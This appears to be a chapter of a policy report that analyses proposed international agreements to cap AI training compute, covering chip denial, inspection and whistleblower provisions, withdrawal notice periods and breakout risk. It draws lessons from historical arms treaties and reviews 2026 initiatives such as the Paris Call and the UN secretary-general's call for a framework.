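Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. To prevent this, they mainly propose denying chips to countries that do not join. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Because China claims Taiwan, the draft agreement would let Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

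If an outsider got the chips anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its data centres, and attack them as a last resort. The draft calls on all members not to treat such an attack as a provocation. China would find that hard to accept if the target were a friendly government, as would the United States if the target were an ally. Members would also hesitate to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

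The naval treaties had escalator clauses, which let members exceed the limits in response to an outsider's shipbuilding. Such clauses suit weapons that are dangerous mainly when a rival has them, because a larger battleship gives some protection against a rival's. If members fear that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, a second project would only add to the danger. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant to keep members ahead of an outsider, so it makes sense if they fear being overtaken but not if they fear the technology itself.

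### Room for reinterpretation

The ABM Treaty's wording allowed Ronald Reagan's lawyers to argue that it did not cover tests of new technologies. Scher and colleagues try to avoid that problem by defining AI broadly, so that nobody can escape the agreement by inventing an alternative to machine learning. Under their proposal, any unauthorised development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer claimed.

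The exemptions are weaker because the technical body could allow training above the cap for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considered safe. It would also decide whether governments had to ban or only monitor each type of restricted research. Government lawyers could argue over those boundaries for years, although the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions.

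Japanese governments stretched Article 9 partly because they could not amend it. The American and Chinese governments would have less need to stretch this agreement, since they could amend it together without any other member's consent. That would help them tighten the rules quickly when methods improved, but it would also let them abandon the limits if both decided that AI was less dangerous or more profitable than they had thought.

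### What inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take less than 12 days, and could reach ten times the cap in about four months. A government could therefore seriously violate the agreement with a cluster that its rivals might not find.

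A member could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The Allied commission in Germany slowed down in the 1920s after a similar change gave British officers a veto. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by encouraging whistleblowers, whom other members would offer asylum, and by leaving both countries free to use their own intelligence.

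Inspectors would also see valuable secrets, including the code and data for every large training run. The same trade-off between transparency and security is most severe at military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at these sites, although a rival would worry about them most. Chips that reported what kind of work they were doing without revealing its content would ease the problem, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

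Fujimoto and Benz see the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. Its members never agreed on inspections, partly because both governments and companies do biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. All three are also true of AI. But AI depends, at least for now, on large numbers of expensive chips from very few factories, and inspectors could count those chips.

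### Four months' notice

Finke based his notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the cap and is starting to build a data centre. He cites 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months as the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre. Because members need time to respond, he recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most treaties.

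The result depends on how soon a member notices the project. In the table below, the member gives notice immediately and already has the data centres it needs.

| Outsider's construction time | Member notices after | Free with 4 months' notice | Free with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 5 months before the outsider finishes | 3 months after |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month after the outsider finishes | 9 months after |

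If the outsider builds at the record speed, a four-month notice period is enough only if members detect the construction on the first day. Finke concedes that construction may become faster still. A shorter notice period would help with that, but it would give the remaining members less protection against a member that wanted to leave and race ahead. Such a member would not have to build anything, because the cap applies to training runs and its data centres would already exist. It could break out in little more than the time a training run takes. It also might not wait for the notice period to end. The United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty's limits as soon as the American notice period began.

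Scher and colleagues would lengthen the breakout time by taking away a departing member's chips and chipmaking equipment. Without them, it would need years to recover. But a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to give up the means of protecting them, and might cheat secretly instead of giving notice. The rule could also encourage members to leave at the first sign of trouble, as the wartime rule in the landmine convention may have done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get a bomb. They mention a stronger option, remote switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

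Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because an outsider might catch up. If none could, he would drop the clause, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty's relative success. That treaty is poor support for his view because, as his appendix explains, any party could end it on two years' notice. The appendix also puts Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period", but Japan gave it in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing.

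The Washington treaty is better evidence for a minimum term. No member could leave before the end of 1936, which may have kept the treaty in force through the Manchurian crisis. An AI agreement could rule out withdrawal for its first year or two. A term as long as the naval one would be hard to justify because training methods change so quickly.

### Whether AI is too different from weapons

Many scholars doubt that much can be learned about AI from arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. AI is useful throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons have one purpose. AI is also software, which is hard to detect, and it changes quickly and is built by private companies. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little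 doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

AI's commercial value may be the most serious difference between limits on AI and the naval limits of 1922. The naval powers accepted limits largely because battleships were expensive and earned nothing. A compute cap would also save money, but companies and governments would give up products that people want to buy. They would therefore have to fear AI much more than the naval powers feared battleships to accept a cap.

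Private development of AI is less of an obstacle. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed laws to make its companies comply with the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances. AI companies may have more political influence than those industries did, but they disagree about how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

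The usual answer to the problem of software is to inspect hardware instead. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification included in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker concludes that the difficulties could be manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. This does not help with a model that someone has already released or stolen, because anyone can copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and they spread more easily than anything in nuclear technology.

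The speed of AI development is harder to deal with because, as Fujimoto and Benz note, the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. The INF Treaty took six years from Reagan's first offer to the signing. If what a fixed cap permits triples each year (g = 3), a cap proposed at the start of such talks would permit 729 times as much by the end. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with measures that build confidence through openness.

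Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because failures are instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could object to a freeze on AI for the same reason, although Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under their cap.

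Other researchers would put more effort into coping with powerful AI than into preventing it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), argue that society's resilience deserves more attention. A country can protect its hospitals and power stations from cyberattacks whatever its rivals do, and it has more reason to do so as the threat grows. Resilience can also make a cap easier to keep, because it reduces the loss a state suffers if it holds back while its rival arms (L in the worked game from the theory chapter).

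Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks will always be cheaper than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get better AI before defenders have fixed their systems. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but not a reason to neglect it.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than either proposal calls for. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that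 no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Either way, it would restrict how the two countries use AI but not which systems they develop.

Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The Call sets no common limit on risk, and the two most important AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign it.

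Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about accidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A framework open to every UN member could leave fewer countries outside than the Paris Call does. Oversight could also address the weak checking that undermined earlier limits, if inspectors had a right of access.

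None of these initiatives includes a cap, so they cannot yet fail through displacement or a badly chosen notice period. They are closer to the first stages of the gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch, in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. They negotiate a cap only after these steps. The channel announced in September would be a start, but the two governments have announced no exchange of reports or warnings.

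Smaller countries have their own demands. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would deny chips to countries that stayed out and let members use them at monitored sites. Regional pools could be among those sites, which would give poorer countries a reason to join.
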